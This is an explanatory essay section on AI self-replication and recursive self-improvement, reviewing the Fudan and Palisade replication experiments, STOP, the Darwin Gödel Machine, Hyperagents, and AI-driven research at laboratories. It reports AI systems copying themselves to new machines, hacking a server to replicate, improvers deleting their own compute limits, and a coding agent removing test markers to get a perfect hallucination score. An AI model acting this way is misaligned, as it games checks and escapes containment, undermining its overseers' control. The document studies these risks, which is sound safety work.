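In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had replicated themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). Each system combined a language model with a harness, the ordinary software that runs a model and gives it tools. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both of which anyone can download. The researchers told each system to create a running copy of itself on the same computer, and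 then left it alone. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten.

A trial counted as a success only if it produced a second system that worked like the first and kept running independently of it. The first system had to copy the files and start the two programs that make up a working system, one to serve the model and the other to send it queries and carry out its commands. In three trials, the Llama system failed to identify what replication required. One of its mistakes was to start a dummy program in place of the model. In another failed trial, a system stopped itself by shutting down its own model over a suspected conflict between programs.

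The researchers made replication much easier by keeping the system's code and weights together in one folder, starting the system there, and giving it a command line and a computer powerful enough to run two systems at once. At every step, the harness also prompted the model to list what was still missing and to plan three steps ahead. But the model had to produce the plan and the commands, sometimes over more than 30 steps. This is self-replication by the scrambling test in the second section, because a model with scrambled weights could not have planned anything.

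OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could do only a few parts of a self-replication task. These results are compatible with Fudan's because the companies used different tasks and their harnesses did less to prompt the models to plan.

In March 2025 the same team, Pan, Dai and colleagues, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate. Each system had ten trials. This time the copy had to run and answer queries on a separate device, although that device was virtual and the system was allowed to use it. Systems with the largest models had up to two hours.

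The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. No system succeeded unless its model averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Developers had trained these models to write, reason and use computers, and the ability to replicate came with those skills. The experiments give no sign that replication improved the skills in turn. Each copy had the same weights and code as its original, so it was equally capable. The researchers also told some systems to instruct their copies to replicate, and some of these chains worked, but the last copy in a longer chain would still have the same weights.

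RepliBench, a benchmark published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, breaks replication into smaller tasks. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, setting up a copy on new computers and keeping it running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, but were improving rapidly.

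A harder test followed in May 2026. The Fudan systems already had access to the computers they copied themselves to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, systems had to break into a vulnerable server before they could set up a copy on it. The success rates were:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% |
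| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |

The Qwen systems transferred their own weights, and their copies repeated the process on new targets. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of the other three models, so those models presumably could not have copied their own. Their scores show that they can set up a working AI on another computer, which is slightly different from self-replication as defined here.

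The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one from the previous generation, so success does not depend on size alone. But in both cases the success rate rose only after a company trained a better model. Malware that uses a language model to spread itself can likewise reach more computers without becoming more capable.

A copy could try to improve itself, but so could the original. Replication might mainly add computing power, if the copy runs on a machine that the original couldn't use. A system in a laboratory doesn't need to replicate to get that, because the laboratory can give it more chips.

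### STOP, an improver that rewrites itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program for improving solutions, called an improver, could use a language model to rewrite its own code. The improver takes a function for scoring solutions, an initial solution and a language model. The starting version asks the model for several better solutions, scores them and returns the best.

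Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can take its own code as the first attempt. It then needs a score for improvers, and the researchers used the average score of the solutions that an improver finds for a set of ordinary tasks. The rounds go like this:

```
improver 1 = improver 0 (score for improvers, improver 0, language model)
improver 2 = improver 1 (score for improvers, improver 1, language model)
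```

Perry's solver worked on itself in much the same way in 1984, but it chose its changes from menus. A language model can propose any change it can write as code.

The main test was a puzzle with strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether the bits in certain positions include an odd number of ones. The solution has to predict the labels of new strings from examples, some of which are mislabeled. The average score on fresh puzzles rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. All three had the same access to the improver's code and the same freedom to rewrite it, so the difference came from the quality of the changes they proposed.

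Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round with GPT-4, and tried it on five tasks that had played no part in its development:

| Task | Starting improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network to cut as many links as possible | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit-string puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
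| A string problem from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The gains on new tasks suggest that the improvement method had become better, at least for problems of this kind. GPT-4 had proposed several well-known search methods, including genetic algorithms. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks is not necessarily better at rewriting improvers, so the gains could stop after any round.

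Only the improver's code changed, while GPT-4, the scoring function and the loop that ran the rounds stayed the same. Because the model did not change, Zelikman and colleagues wrote that "this is not full recursive self-improvement". The loop passed the improver its own source code, so the improver didn't need to obtain that code the way a quine does. The improver returned a new version as text, and the loop ran that version in the next round. GPT-4 stayed on OpenAI's servers throughout and never had to copy itself.

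The researchers also saw why it helps to keep some things out of the improver's reach. They first put the limits on its computing budget in its own prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the same idea to a complete coding agent. Its name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent, which used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. An outer program then repeated the following cycle:

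1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have produced few working offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on coding tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

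After 80 cycles, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14 to 38 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

Both results come from the same subsets of tasks that the outer program used to choose between agents, and such scores tend to be too high because the top agent may have won partly by luck. When the researchers ran the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, it scored 30.7 per cent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had not been exposed to Polyglot, scored 28.9 per cent there, about twice the starting agent's score. When both agents used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench and the starting agent scored 19.0 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have been real.

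Only the agent's own code changed, while the language model, the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. The first editing tool could only view or replace a whole file, and later agents gave themselves a tool that could view selected lines and replace a single passage. Some agents also began making several attempts at a problem and picking the best. The outer program did the copying, since it preserved the parent's code when the parent produced a changed version. No agent had to set itself up on another machine, and the researchers ran all of them in isolated environments.

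The archive mattered a great deal, though. The researchers tried one version of the system without it and another in which the original agent made all the changes. A reader's summary on the Hugging Face page for *Darwin Godel Machine* gives the scores on SWE-bench:

| Version of the system | Best score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 50% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent kept | 23% |

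Most of the gain disappeared without stored versions. In the full run, two of the changes that eventually led to the best agent had made it temporarily worse, just as harmful steps in Avida sometimes led to EQU. But the run without an archive kept its latest agent even if the last change had lowered its score. An agent that undid bad changes, as Schmidhuber's success-story learners did, might have done better than 23 per cent without an archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to the same summary, cost about $22,000.

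In a side experiment on reducing how often a model hallucinates, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect hallucinations. If the agents had also controlled the tests or the archive, such a change could have affected every later generation.

### Improving the improver

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself, because modifying itself is a coding task. An agent that gets better at another skill, such as writing poetry, will not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed, hand-written routine to produce the instructions for each improvement.

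Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that routine. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies the program, and the modifying part can rewrite itself too. They tested this on two tasks besides coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the other was to design a reward that would train a simulated four-legged robot. The median test scores over five runs were:

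| System | Predicting acceptance | Designing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modifying part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement. The starting agent scored nothing because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the correct format. The hyperagents' lead over the machine adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but their lead over hyperagents with a fixed modifying part was, which suggests that letting that part change helped.

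Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested the modifying part more directly. They took hyperagents evolved on the first two tasks and tested them on a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the modifying part and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original modifying part typically made no progress, while the evolved ones made large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved modifying part, not the task-solving part that came with it.

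This is improvement in the ability to improve, so on a modest scale it meets the first section's definition of RSI. But the language model never changed, and the researchers chose the tasks and tests and, in the main experiments, fixed the rule for choosing parents. They say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The archive and the outer program came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so again the agents did not have to replicate by themselves.

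*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, not just by the agent's own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem. This is closer to the in-place editing in the previous section, though it too changes only the code around a language model.

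Hyperagents are unusual in that the part that makes the modifications can itself change. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reviews 45 self-improving systems and finds that the part that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. It also finds that 69 per cent of the systems measure their progress with something a machine can check, such as a test suite or a list of correct answers. Such checks leave out most of what makes research difficult. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) argues that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's strong class.

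Many researchers who claim a better improver haven't tested that claim properly. Suppose improver A raises a system's score from 20 to 40, and improver B then raises it from 40 to 50. B's gain is smaller, but B may be the better improver, because it started with a system that was harder to improve. A fair comparison runs both from the same starting system with the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 26 studies that claimed a better improver, and only 4 had made this comparison. Of the 90 studies in their survey that described their own systems as RSI, 22 per cent had checked the results of at least two complete reruns. We therefore know much more about whether these systems end up better than about whether they get better at making improvements.

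### AI research inside the laboratories

The agents in these experiments could not change the models they ran on, but inside AI companies, models now help to build their successors. *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay in which Favaro and Clark define RSI, describes how far this has gone at Anthropic. By May 2026, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

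Some of this work contributes directly to new models. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A company with faster training programs can train a better successor on the same chips.

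Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. Running several agents in parallel saved time, since a single agent working without a break would have needed 33 days. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

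In November, the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its conclusions that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The assessment is hard to check because, as it states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

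METR also tests publicly available models on long tasks to measure their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. In June, Anthropic had put the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months, down from an earlier seven. Models were still weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

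Designing an experiment falls between these two kinds of task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. *TasteVal* compared each model with the best attempt at each problem from a pool of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, meaning that it could reach the same score with about 43 per cent of the computing power. The uncertainty range for that estimate was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

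On this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn used the final scores instead, they found no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout.

Models are worse at choosing which problem to work on, a choice people make for them in TasteVal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, as judged by experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Anthropic likewise reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. These gaps matter for RSI because an AI that designs its successor unaided would have to decide what to work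 on.

### Did any of this rely on self-replication?

None of this research describes progress that came from a model copying its own weights. Laboratories use many instances of their models to do research, but company staff and software can start those instances. The evidence that Anthropic redacted might include an exception, though a company has little reason to make a model copy its own weights when one command already does this reliably.

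Delegation is the closest thing to an exception. Anthropic says its agents can hand over hours of work to other agents, and an agent that does so may well start another instance of the same model. The agent's request starts the new instance, but the company's servers supply the weights and computing power. If the company switches off the servers, both agents stop. Pan and colleagues left commercial models out of their experiments because a copy that depends on the company's server is not a separate system.

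The systems that have copied their own weights in tests are also not the ones that have sped up AI research most. The Fudan and Palisade teams used models that anyone can download, and most of those models were weaker than the best of their time. Anthropic's research relies on models whose weights it keeps private. So far, the systems that replicate are not ahead, nor are they catching up because they replicate. We would expect one or the other if self-replication were an important step towards RSI.

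### One danger or two in the safety frameworks

The Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017, covered self-improving and self-replicating systems in a single principle. OpenAI's first safety framework also grouped them together, in a category called model autonomy. This category covered automated AI research and, as Pan and colleagues note, listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk. Google DeepMind tested its models for "self-proliferation", and Anthropic for "autonomous replication and adaptation". Both terms refer to an AI spreading and sustaining itself without help.

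AI companies have since separated self-replication from self-improvement in their safety frameworks. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it made AI self-improvement one of three main categories with formal thresholds and put autonomous replication on a separate list of risks that needed more research.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than, say, a larger supply of chips. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it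 "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Neither condition requires copying. The Qwen system that replicated in nine of ten trials would fall far short of this threshold, and Claude could cross it without replicating, so a test for one danger can't replace a test for the other.

Safety evaluations still treat replication separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, devotes a section to it and defines it as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision". One of its tests puts agents in an environment where an automated process keeps shutting down the services they have deployed. Replication evaluations concern whether people can keep an AI contained, while Anthropic's threshold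 concerns how fast AI is changing. The precautions also differ, because strict control over weights and computers makes replication harder but does little to slow research that a company has authorised.

The two dangers are still connected, because the Fudan results suggest that models get better at replicating as their general ability increases. A laboratory that uses AI to speed up its research will probably produce models that are better at copying themselves, even if it never trains them to do so. According to Palisade's report, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all regard self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. In those scenarios, the AI mostly becomes capable by other means and might then replicate itself.
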